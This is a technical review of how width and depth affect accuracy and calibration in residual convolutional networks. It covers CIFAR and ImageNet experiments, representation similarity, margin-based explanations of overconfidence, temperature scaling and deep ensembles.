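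*Wide Residual Networks* compares deeper, narrower networks with shallower, wider ones. The networks have 16 to 40 layers and widening factors of up to 12. Each network was trained for 200 epochs on the CIFAR training sets, with random crops and horizontal flips as the only data augmentation. Three pairs of networks in the results have similar parameter counts.

| Deeper network | Wider network | CIFAR-10 error (deeper, wider) | CIFAR-100 error (deeper, wider) |
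|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-4 (8.9M) | WRN-16-8 (11.0M) | 4.97%, 4.81% | 22.89%, 22.07% |
| WRN-22-8 (17.2M) | WRN-16-10 (17.1M) | 4.38%, 4.56% | 21.22%, 21.59% |
| WRN-40-8 (35.7M) | WRN-28-10 (36.5M) | 4.66%, 4.17% | not reported, 20.50% |

WRN-28-10 beat WRN-40-8 by almost half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. WRN-16-8 also beat WRN-40-4, though it has 24% more parameters. But at 17 million parameters the deeper network, WRN-22-8, did slightly better on both datasets. So wider networks are not always more accurate, and a good depth for these networks seems to be between 16 and 40 layers. Some of the gaps are also close to the noise. The CIFAR-10 results list WRN-40-2 twice, with errors of 5.33% and 5.43%.

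The results are similar when the widening factor is fixed. With k = 8, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 4.81% at 16 layers to 4.38% at 22, then rose to 4.66% at 40. The CIFAR-100 results support Zagoruyko and Komodakis's conclusion that widening consistently improves performance, but on CIFAR-10 the error rose slightly from WRN-22-8 to WRN-22-10 (4.38% to 4.44%) and from WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-12 (4.17% to 4.33%).

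These results fit the path view, under which replacing blocks with channels should reduce accuracy only slightly as long as enough blocks remain in sequence. However, the poor result at 40 layers may be due more to overfitting than to depth. With dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, WRN-40-10 had errors of 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.89% and 18.85% for WRN-28-10. The extra layers no longer increased error, although the WRN-40-10 result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence.

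Accuracy also depends on how many layers each shortcut spans, which a layer count doesn't capture. Zagoruyko and Komodakis built four versions of WRN-40-2 with the same number of layers and parameters, but with one, two, three or four convolutions in each block. Their CIFAR-10 errors were 6.69%, 5.43%, 5.65% and 5.93%, respectively. The number of convolutions per block affected the error more than the network's shape did in any of the matched pairs.

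The best-known comparison in "Wide Residual Networks" is with the thin network of 1,001 layers. With simpler image normalisation than in the table above, WRN-40-4 had errors of 4.53% on CIFAR-10 and 21.18% on CIFAR-100, against 4.92% and 22.71% for the thin network. WRN-28-10 reached 4.00% and 19.25%. It has 3.6 times as many parameters as the thin network but trained 1.6 times faster.

WRN-40-4's eightfold speed advantage is hard to dispute, but its accuracy advantage at equal size is less certain. Training the 1,001-layer network on batches of 64 images instead of 128 lowered its CIFAR-10 error to 4.64%, which removed most of WRN-40-4's lead.

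### Where depth still helped on ImageNet

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also widened the 18-layer and 34-layer ImageNet networks and reported that networks with comparable parameter counts did about equally well. In their figures, however, the deeper networks had lower error. An 18-layer network with 45.6 million parameters had an error of 25.58%, and a 34-layer one with 48.6 million had 24.5%. At larger sizes, the 34-layer network had a lower error with fewer parameters, at 23.39% with 86.0 million, compared with 24.06% with 101.8 million for the 18-layer network.

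The ordinary ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, had a lower error (24.01%) than the 48.6-million-parameter network. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suggested that bottleneck blocks may suit ImageNet better, or that the harder task may need more layers. They then widened ResNet-50, which showed that width helps a bottleneck network but did not distinguish between the two explanations.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error | Time per batch, relative to WRN-50-2 |
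|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5M | 22.44% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2M | 22.16% | 1.24 |
| WRN-50-2 | 68.9M | 21.90% | 1.00 |
| ResNet-200 | 64.7M | 21.66% | 1.66 |

The wider WRN-50-2 was more accurate than ResNet-152, with a third of the layers and a shorter running time. The deeper ResNet-200 was more accurate than WRN-50-2 and had fewer parameters, so the advantage of width in this comparison was in running time, not parameter count. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that going beyond 50 layers is unnecessary, citing the computation required.

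### What wide and deep networks learn

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, repeated much of the CIFAR experiment with a different training schedule of 300 epochs, then examined the networks' internal representations. The networks reached these accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Layers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
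| 14 | 67.8% | 72.9% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| 20 | 69.4% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| 26 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| 38 | 72.3% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 80.5% |

Narrow networks kept improving up to 38 layers, while those with k of 4 or more did best at 26. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best depth is between 16 and 40 layers.

They also trained much deeper thin networks, which allows a fairer comparison of depth and width. Extending the thin 14-layer network to 56 layers gave an accuracy of 73.3%, and doubling its channels instead gave about the same accuracy, 72.9%, with a somewhat smaller network. Extending it to 164 layers gave 73.9% with roughly 2.6 million parameters, while quadrupling its channels gave 77.0% with roughly 2.7 million. On CIFAR-10, these two larger networks reached 94.4% and 95.4%, respectively. Depth helps a small network about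 as much as width does, but in thin networks the benefit of adding depth levels off much sooner.

To compare what different layers compute, Nguyen and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put a layer's outputs in a matrix X with one row per image. The matrix K = XXᵀ then holds a number for every pair of images that measures how similar the layer's outputs are for those two images. A second layer gives a matrix L of the same size, even if it has a different number of channels. After subtracting the row and column averages from both matrices, one computes

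CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A value of 1 means that both layers have the same pattern of similarities between images, apart from scale.

In sufficiently wide or deep networks, CKA was very high across a long run of layers, mostly in the last two stages. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "block structure", after the square it makes in a plot, not after residual blocks. The structure depends on the size of the network relative to its training set, since it also appeared in smaller networks trained on less data.

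Inside the block structure, one direction of variation accounts for most of the differences between images and passes from layer to layer almost unchanged. These layers seem to contribute little to classification. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's output, its accuracy hardly rose from one layer to the next within the structure. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage also had little effect on test accuracy, but it had a larger effect in networks without the structure.

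This redundancy closely resembles diminishing feature reuse, but widening does not prevent it, since very wide networks develop it just as very deep ones do. It is a sign that the network has more capacity than the data can use, whether that capacity comes from width or depth.

Networks of different shapes with the same accuracy make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 thin 62-layer networks and 200 14-layer networks with k = 2 on CIFAR-10. The two groups had average accuracies of 94.09% and 94.08%, but their accuracy on individual images differed much more than it did between two groups of networks with the same architecture.

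The ImageNet comparison used two versions of ResNet-50 with only the third stage enlarged, either from 6 blocks to 17 or to 2.8 times the width. Both had an accuracy of about 78.0%. Accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 50. The wide networks were better on 68 classes of structures and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%) and the deep ones on 62 classes of consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%), while both had 81.6% on dogs. These 0.3-point differences took dozens of training runs to detect and are too small to guide the choice of network. Class membership explained only 11% of the variation in image-level differences. Still, networks with equal overall accuracy can differ in their accuracy on particular classes, so there is no reason to assume that their confidence or robustness will match.

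### Scaling rules and the length of training

In 2019, Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced EfficientNet, a family of compact convolutional networks scaled in image resolution as well as depth and width. Their compound scaling rule increases all three together in fixed proportions. It became popular because a designer could find the proportions on a small network and then apply them to large ones.

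*Revisiting ResNets* disputes that last step. It reports experiments on ImageNet networks with 26 to 400 layers, a quarter to twice the usual width, and five resolutions. Each network was trained for 350 passes through the data, with stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting) for larger networks. In small networks, the error depended mainly on total computation and shape made little difference, but large networks that needed the same computation had quite different accuracies. A rule fitted to small networks would therefore miss most of the effect of shape in large ones.

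The better choice also depended on the length of training. Widening gave higher accuracy after 10 epochs and deepening after 350, while the result after 100 depended on the resolution. These comparisons started at 101 layers. In the longest runs, widening sometimes lowered accuracy even with extra regularisation. The suggested reason is that widening adds more parameters than deepening, particularly when the new layers go into the early stages, and so makes overfitting more likely.

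The resulting advice is to add depth when overfitting is a risk and width otherwise. How often the data is repeated probably matters more here than training time. *Revisiting ResNets* cites large projects that chose wider networks and trained for about 40 passes on 300 million images. Counting repeats, those networks trained on 12 billion images, far more than the 450 million or so in 350 passes through ImageNet, but they saw each image much less often.

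*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary ImageNet training. It found that scaling width, depth and resolution together was very effective for slim networks like EfficientNet, but that widening was "ineffective for ResNet backbones", so the researchers increased only depth and resolution. According to *Revisiting ResNets*, however, they widened their network by about 1.5 times when training on a much larger dataset.

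These results are hard to reconcile with the CIFAR experiments, where training also repeats a small dataset hundreds of times but widening usually improves accuracy more than deepening. This is probably partly because the thin CIFAR network has only 16 to 64 channels per stage, while a standard large ImageNet network has 256 to 2,048 and so gains less from adding more. Starting width cannot fully explain the difference, because even the widest CIFAR networks in Nguyen and colleagues' results got worse as depth increased from 26 to 38 layers. ImageNet is also a harder task with far more images, and the *Revisiting ResNets* recipe has much stronger regularisation, so extra layers may be more useful there and less likely to cause overfitting.

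### Two studies from 2026

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, asked when adding a layer should help at all. They start with a trained network and insert a residual block whose output is initially zero, so that the predictions stay the same. Suppose some small change to the new block would lower the expected loss on new data. With high probability, the enlarged network then satisfies

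R_new ≤ R_old − G − T + 2ε

Here R_old and R_new are the expected losses before and after the expansion. G is the reduction available from that small change, T is any further reduction in training loss that the optimiser finds, and ε is an allowance for the gap between training loss and expected loss. The allowance shrinks with more training data and generally grows with the size of the network. If G + T is greater than 2ε, the new block is sure to reduce the expected loss. Otherwise, the expected loss may rise or fall.

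Width matters because the helpful change has to be estimated from a finite training set, and the estimate may point in the wrong direction for new data. Cheng and colleagues show that this error becomes less likely in wider networks if the average gradient at the insertion point, G, grows with width. They expect G to shrink as a network gets deeper, so adding depth should eventually require adding width too.

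The researchers trained 765 networks on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each combination of 17 depths (8 to 104 layers) and nine widths (a quarter to four times the standard width), and a similar range on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, test loss fell and then rose as depth increased, especially in narrow networks. Adding layers lowered the loss much more reliably in wide networks. On CIFAR-100, the loss did not rise again, and the researchers suggest that 104 layers may have been too few for this to happen. Widening reduced the loss substantially up to a moderate width and made little difference after that.

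The rebound is limited evidence about accuracy for two reasons. First, the experiment measured test loss, which confident mistakes can raise even when accuracy does not fall. Overconfidence was likely because the weight decay was very weak (a fiftieth of what Zagoruyko and Komodakis used) and training could last up to 1,000 passes. Nguyen and colleagues' thin networks showed no drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 164 layers. Second, every network in this experiment started from random weights, whereas the theorem is about inserting a block into a trained network. Cheng and colleagues found that the average gradient just before the final layer shrinks with depth, as their explanation requires, but it would also shrink in any network that fits its training data better.

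Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, share three authors with that study and refine its argument about width. They take the average gradient at the insertion point over M training examples and, separately, over K test examples. If the dot product of the two averages is positive, a small enough step that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss. They derive the mean and variance of this dot product and show that the chance of a zero or negative value is at most

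1 / (1 + n × d), with n = MK / (M + K + 1)

The effective alignment dimension d is large when the gradients of different examples mostly agree. With M = K = 8 and d = 5, n is about 3.8 and the chance is at most 5%.

They trained 20-layer residual networks at four widths, eight times each, for 64,000 steps.

| Width relative to standard | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
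| 0.5 | 0.07M | 88.21 ± 0.21% | 58.25 ± 0.57% |
| 1 | 0.27M | 91.56 ± 0.30% | 67.19 ± 0.25% |
| 2 | 1.07M | 93.61 ± 0.15% | 72.00 ± 0.27% |
| 4 | 4.29M | 94.49 ± 0.35% | 75.67 ± 0.27% |

Accuracy rose with every doubling, though by less each time, and d rose too. The gains are many times the standard deviation between runs (the figure after ±), so width clearly caused them. It is much less clear that better-aligned gradients are the reason. With all 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of CIFAR, n is about 8,300, so even a d of 1 would put the chance of misalignment at roughly 0.01%, leaving almost no misalignment for extra width to reduce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only the direction of the change in loss, not its size.

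Their experiment did not include deeper networks, so it cannot show that adding channels was the best use of the extra parameters. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that it was, at least at the third size in the table. A 20-layer network with k = 2 reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 94.3% and 74.0% of a thin 110-layer network with about 1.7 million parameters.

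### How far a shared recipe can go

Training every network with the same recipe lets researchers attribute differences in accuracy to shape. But the recipe may suit one shape better than another, as the effect of batch size on the 1,001-layer network shows. The recipe can also affect accuracy more than shape does. The standard 20-layer network reached 67.2% on CIFAR-100 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 69.4% in Nguyen and colleagues'. With four times the channels, it reached 75.7% and 77.6%, respectively. These gaps of about two points are larger than the gap between the two shapes in any of Zagoruyko and Komodakis's matched pairs.

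In *Revisiting ResNets*, better training methods alone raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 200-layer network from 79.0% to 82.2%. The training settings also interact. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point until regularisation was increased, and dropout lowered accuracy until weight decay was reduced. A fair comparison of network shapes would therefore tune these settings separately for each shape. *Revisiting ResNets* did this for regularisation, and its 350-epoch runs provide the strongest evidence in favour of depth. The CIFAR experiments generally used one recipe for all shapes, so they may underestimate the deeper networks.

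The matched pairs were also trained on datasets that are small by current standards, with every image repeated many times. The wide networks trained on 300 million images suggest that width becomes more useful relative to depth when data is plentiful, but their width was a design choice and not part of a controlled comparison. All the experiments here measured accuracy on unaltered images, and the best combination of width and depth can be different under adversarial attack.

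## Controlled experiments on calibration

In the best-known experiments, adding layers or channels to a residual network makes it more accurate but also more overconfident. Temperature scaling removes most of this overconfidence. These experiments rarely compare width and depth in networks of equal size, so it is much less clear which harms calibration more.

### Two series of networks on CIFAR-100

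Guo and colleagues trained two series of residual networks on CIFAR-100. One series varied in depth, with 64 channels in every layer, and the other varied in width, with 14 layers. The error fell in both series as the networks grew, but ECE rose substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", only that greater capacity and weak regularisation are closely related to miscalibration. They also vary width and depth one at a time, without comparing wide and deep networks of matched size. A fair test of width against depth would compare networks with about the same number of weights, such as a 14-layer network with 128 channels per layer and a 50-layer network with 64.

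The closest to a controlled comparison is in their results for published designs, which include a thin 110-layer residual network and a wide 32-layer one. They don't give the wide network's widening factor, so the comparison is at similar error, not equal size.

| Network | Dataset | Error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, thin | CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
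| 32 layers, wide | CIFAR-10 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% |
| 110 layers, thin | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 32 layers, wide | CIFAR-100 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| 110 layers, thin, with stochastic depth | CIFAR-100 | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% |

The wide and deep networks were about equally overconfident on CIFAR-10, and the deep one was slightly worse on CIFAR-100. After temperature scaling, the wide network had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 but higher ECE on CIFAR-100, so neither shape had a consistent advantage. The training method mattered more. Stochastic depth lowered the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 by 3.9 points, while the gap between the deep and wide networks was 1.5 points.

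### How training produces overconfidence

Guo and colleagues explain the trend by what happens late in training. An example's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. With two classes and margin m, the probability of the true class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The cross-entropy loss is never zero. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can no longer lower the loss much by correcting mistakes, but it can still lower it by increasing the margins. Doubling the weights of the final layer, for example, doubles every margin without changing any prediction.

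The network still misclassifies some test images, and the margins on those images also grow, in favor of the wrong class. Suppose a two-class network gets every training image right but only 75 of 100 test images, and all its margins have the same size. The table shows what happens as the margins grow.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on a test mistake | Test NLL | Test ECE |
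|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.563 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.627 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 1.018 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 2.000 | 0.250 |

Training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training continues to increase the margin. Test accuracy stays at 75%, while test NLL more than triples. Test NLL is lowest at a margin of about 1.1, which gives a confidence of 0.75. A temperature of about 7.3 would reduce a margin of 8 to this value.

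Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 epochs, test error and test NLL dropped immediately. NLL then got worse for the rest of training, while error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest NLL would therefore have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. The best temperature also rose throughout training, as it should if the margins keep growing.

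A larger network can fit the training set more completely and reach a lower training loss, so on this account it should end up more confident. This is an inference, because the training curves come from one network. They are good evidence for the mechanism, but not that it causes the difference between small and large networks. The mechanism would also explain why Cheng and colleagues saw test loss rise with depth in narrow CIFAR-10 networks.

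### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Weight decay penalises large weights in the training loss, which counteracts the growth of margins. Guo and colleagues varied it in a 110-layer network whose only other regularisation was data augmentation and batch normalisation. ECE kept improving well beyond the weight decay value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to set it too low for calibration.

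If a large network needs more regularisation than a small one, a fixed weight decay will make the large network look worse. The trend in the two series could therefore partly reflect the choice of training recipe.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, partly tested whether wider networks are more confident when regularization is tuned for each size. They trained wide residual networks and VGG networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuning weight decay and dropout separately for each size. The residual networks had from 5 to 453 channels in the first stage, compared with 160 in WRN-28-10. The best temperature still increased with width, so wider networks were more confident even with this tuning. Some networks were underconfident rather than overconfident, since the best temperature was below 1 for some combinations of dataset and architecture.

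Batch normalisation also affects calibration. Guo and colleagues found that adding it to a 6-layer convolutional network without shortcuts slightly improved accuracy but raised ECE, whatever learning rate they used. Batch normalisation can't explain a trend among residual networks that all have it, but it does weaken comparisons between generations of networks, such as that between LeNet and the 110-layer network. LeNet predates batch normalisation and has far fewer layers, so its low ECE is poor evidence about depth.

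### Margins, curvature and the choice of optimiser

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, connect the margin to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers (methods for updating the weights) and tracked curvature and ECE throughout. On the training images, the two rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92.

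Their explanation is that both depend on the same average over examples:

Q = average of e^(−m)

Small margins make Q large. If the network classifies every training example correctly and there are K classes, Morosini and colleagues prove that

Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

where ECE is measured on the training set. Curvature has an upper limit that is also proportional to Q, as long as small changes in the weights don't move the logits too much. When all the margins grow, Q shrinks towards zero and takes both quantities with it.

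The bounds are loose. With 10 classes, ECE can be anywhere from a tenth of Q to nine times Q. On test data only an upper bound applies, and it is usually too large to be useful. Every misclassified example has a negative margin and contributes more than 1 to the average, so Q is larger than the error rate. For a CIFAR-100 network with an error of 28%, the upper bound on ECE is greater than 27, but ECE can never exceed 1.

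The correlation between curvature and test ECE was above 0.95 for three optimisers, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of the update in different directions. Muon produced very large margins and almost no ECE on the training data, but it left the network badly overconfident on test images. Guo and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but here the optimiser causes it rather than the size of the network.

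Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared the usual loss with a modified one that penalises the network when small adversarial perturbations change its predictions and when its margins change steeply with the input.

| Optimiser | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, modified loss | ECE, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 75.2% | 8.1% | 80.1% | 5.6% |
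| AdamW | 80.7% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 6.5% | 81.7% | 1.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 85.0% | 2.0% | 85.2% | 1.7% |

With the usual loss, networks of the same shape had ECEs between 2.0% and 8.1%. However, training lasted only about 26 passes through the data, and accuracy was well below the 91.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for a 20-layer network of standard width. Differences between optimisers may shrink with longer training. Morosini and colleagues did not vary width or depth, so the main implication here is that a difference in ECE between two shapes may come from how well the optimiser suits each one rather than from the shapes themselves.

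### Overconfidence without excess parameters

Guo and colleagues' mechanism requires a network that can fit its whole training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that a model far too small to do this can still be overconfident.

One study examined logistic regression, which is a one-layer network with two classes and no hidden units. It predicts the first class with probability s(ŵ·x), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), x is the input and ŵ is the list of learned weights. The labels follow a model of this form with true weights w, and there are many more examples than weights. Even so, when the number of examples n and the number of weights d both grow large with d/n fixed at a small value, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level. The calibration error is roughly proportional to d/n.

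The reason lies in an exact formula. Let θ be the angle between the learned and true weights, and let Z be a random number from a standard normal distribution. Among inputs for which the model predicts probability p, the true probability is the average over Z of

s( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × s⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ × sin θ × Z )

If the learned weights match the true ones, the average true probability of inputs that the model puts at p is exactly p. If the learned weights are too long, the ratio ‖w‖/‖ŵ‖ is below 1 and pulls the average towards 0.5. If they point in a slightly wrong direction, cos θ does the same. The random term lowers the average further when p is above 0.5, because the curve s flattens out there and a step down lowers the probability more than an equal step up raises it. Suppose the true weights have length 2, and the learned weights have the right length but are 20 degrees off. Inputs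 that the model puts at 0.90 then have an average true probability of about 0.87.

Bai and colleagues conclude that large networks are not the only source of overconfidence. Their result is still consistent with overconfidence growing with size, because the error is proportional to d/n, the ratio of weights to data. Doubling the weights for the same amount of data therefore means about twice the overconfidence. The result does rule out the idea that overconfidence begins only when a model can memorise its training set.

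The theorem is hard to apply to a residual network. The final layer is a form of logistic regression with 64k inputs in the CIFAR design. The theorem assumes that the inputs are random and independent of training, but the earlier layers learn them from the same images. It also assumes no regularisation, and regularisation would generally reduce the error. Bai and colleagues also show that overconfidence is not inevitable, by constructing a replacement for the curve s that makes the fitted model underconfident at some confidence levels.

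### A benchmark with 39,234 architectures

Evidence from two series of networks may not extend to other designs. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration in 117,702 trained convolutional networks from a large public collection. These comprise 39,234 architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels.

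One part of the collection contains 6,466 architectures that differ in how their layers connect. The other part, which bears more directly on width, contains 32,768 architectures that share the same connections and differ only in their number of channels. Each of five positions in the network can have 8 to 64 channels, in steps of 8, which gives 8⁵ combinations.

Tao and colleagues found that the effect of network size on calibration depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose with size among the smallest networks, then fell as networks grew further. On ImageNet16-120, it rose with size. Among networks with the same number of channels at every position, going from 8 to 64 channels changed ECE modestly on CIFAR-10 but raised it from about 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120. They suggest that earlier studies may have found that calibration worsens with size because of survivorship bias, since researchers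 often ignore architectures that perform badly. That would not explain the rise on ImageNet16-120, because the benchmark includes weak networks too.

The relationship between accuracy and calibration depends on which networks one includes. Among CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones also had lower ECE. Across all 6,466 patterns of connections, accuracy and ECE had no clear relationship. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and calibration that some earlier studies suggested.

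The pattern among the accurate networks may arise simply because ECE has an upper limit. If a network is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so ECE can't exceed the error rate. Such a network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 can have an ECE of at most 6%, and each further gain in accuracy lowers that limit. ImageNet16-120 is much harder, so error rates are higher and the limit is too. Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Their 110-layer network has a far lower ECE on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, but its ECE is about three quarters of its error on CIFAR-10 and three fifths on CIFAR-100. A low ECE on an easy dataset therefore doesn't rule out excessively large margins.

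Calibration on one dataset also poorly predicted calibration on another. ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with those on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same kind and size, and none with those on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative. So there is little reason to expect a width chosen for its calibration on a small benchmark to improve calibration on other datasets.

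Choosing the architecture for calibration also brought little improvement on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues ran an automated search for the most accurate network and found one with 93.91% accuracy and an ECE of 4.20%. When they ran the same search with a score that weighted calibration heavily, they found one with 93.62% accuracy and an ECE of 3.90%.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about shape. The networks that differ in channels all have the same depth. None has more than 64 channels at any position, the width of the last stage in the original thin design, while the last stage of WRN-28-10 has 640. They also trained for 90 epochs, compared with 200 or more in most experiments on wide networks. The rise in ECE on ImageNet16-120 is good evidence that width can harm calibration on a hard task, but all the networks tested are narrow by the standards of those experiments.

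### What one temperature corrects

If larger networks differ from smaller ones mainly in the size of their margins, dividing the logits by a suitable number should remove most of the difference. Lobacheva and colleagues tested this on networks of many widths. Without temperature scaling, the NLL of a VGG network on CIFAR-100 did not fall steadily as the network widened. It fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. With the best temperature for each network, the rise disappeared. Calibrated NLL fell steadily and closely followed a power law,

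NLL = c + b × s^a

where s is the number of parameters, b and c are constants, and a is about −0.5. At this rate, a network needs four times the parameters, or twice the width, to halve the distance between its NLL and the limit c.

After temperature scaling, the wider networks had lower NLL, so their probabilities were better overall. Their higher accuracy could explain this even if their calibration didn't improve, but any calibration problem left after scaling was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy.

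ECE after temperature scaling is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues ranked their CIFAR-10 networks by ECE before and after scaling and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. Some of this is probably noise, because scaled ECEs are small enough for estimation bias to matter. They doubled when Tao and colleagues used 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500. A one-point difference between two scaled networks, like the one between the wide and deep networks on CIFAR-100, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

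Temperature scaling also depends on the labels it uses. Datasets normally give each image one correct class, but people disagree about some ambiguous images. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used CIFAR-10H, which has an average of 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. With these labels, a network's probabilities should match the share of people who chose each class. Dogah measured the mismatch with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences over all classes and averages the result over images.

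Suppose a network assigns the same logits to two images, with a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Everyone says the first image is a cat, but only 60% of people say so for the second. The majority label is "cat" for both, so fitting a single temperature to the majority labels pushes both confidences towards 1, which gives a Brier score of 0.16 against the human judgements. Fitting the temperature to the human judgements instead gives both images a confidence of 0.8 and a Brier score of 0.08. No temperature can do better, because images with the same logits always get the same probabilities.

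Dogah trained residual networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10 and fitted two temperatures for each, one to ordinary labels and one to human judgements. The temperature fitted to human judgements was 1.26 to 1.32 times higher, so fitting to ordinary labels had left the networks too confident. For the 50-layer network, switching to the temperature fitted to human judgements lowered the Brier score only slightly, from 0.139 to 0.136. Most of the mismatch remained because it comes from individual images, including the roughly 11% that the network got wrong.

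The two temperatures gave Brier scores that differed by 0.002 for the 18-layer network and by 0.003 for each of the other two. Dogah considers this evidence that the problem grows with size, but the increase of 0.001 is no larger than the variation between runs of the 50-layer network, and the 18-layer network uses a different type of block from the other two. The problem is much larger in language tasks where people often disagree. For three language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the difference averaged 0.079. The concern is therefore real for ambiguous data, but these residual networks provide almost no evidence that depth makes it worse.

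### One wide network or several narrow ones

A parameter budget can also be split among several separate networks. A deep ensemble trains the same design several times from different random weights and averages the predicted probabilities. Averaging helps because the members disagree. The ensemble's Brier score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. For example, if two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a score of 0.18, which is lower than that average by the variance of 0.08.

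Lobacheva and colleagues derive a similar result for NLL. If members give the true class of an image an average probability μ with variance v, an ensemble of n members has an expected NLL of about

−ln μ + v / (2μ²n)

The part of the loss that averaging can remove thus shrinks as 1/n, so doubling the number of members halves it. In their experiments, it shrank slightly more slowly. A single VGG network on CIFAR-100 needed four times the parameters to halve its distance from its own limit. At first, then, adding members reduces the removable part of the loss faster than adding width does.

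But the two limits differ. An ensemble can't improve on −ln μ however many members it has, and very narrow members have a low μ. The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters should therefore be somewhere between one wide network and many very narrow ones. Lobacheva and colleagues did find that, for a wide range of budgets, several networks of medium width had lower calibrated NLL and higher accuracy than one wide network with the same total number of parameters, even when the budget was smaller than the architecture's standard size.

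In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) compare one WRN-28-10, a popular network, with an ensemble of sixteen thinner networks that has the same total number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, the single network had an accuracy of 80.6% and the ensemble reached 82.52%. Each network in the ensemble has about 2.3 million parameters and a quarter of the WRN-28-10's width. Individually, these networks are probably several percentage points less accurate than the WRN-28-10, judging by Nguyen and colleagues' 26-layer networks of similar width.

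It is important to compare ensembles with single networks only after temperature scaling. Averaging reduces overconfidence, which gives an ensemble an advantage in raw NLL that a single network could also get from a better temperature. Lobacheva and colleagues report an advantage in calibrated NLL, which reflects more than a correction of average confidence. Large ensembles still needed temperature scaling, and their best temperature rose with the width of the member networks.

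Very wide residual networks gained less from averaging, and the performance that large ensembles approached eventually got worse as their members widened. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect the widest networks needed more careful regularisation, because turning regularisation off strengthened the effect. Another possibility is that wider networks disagree with one another less.

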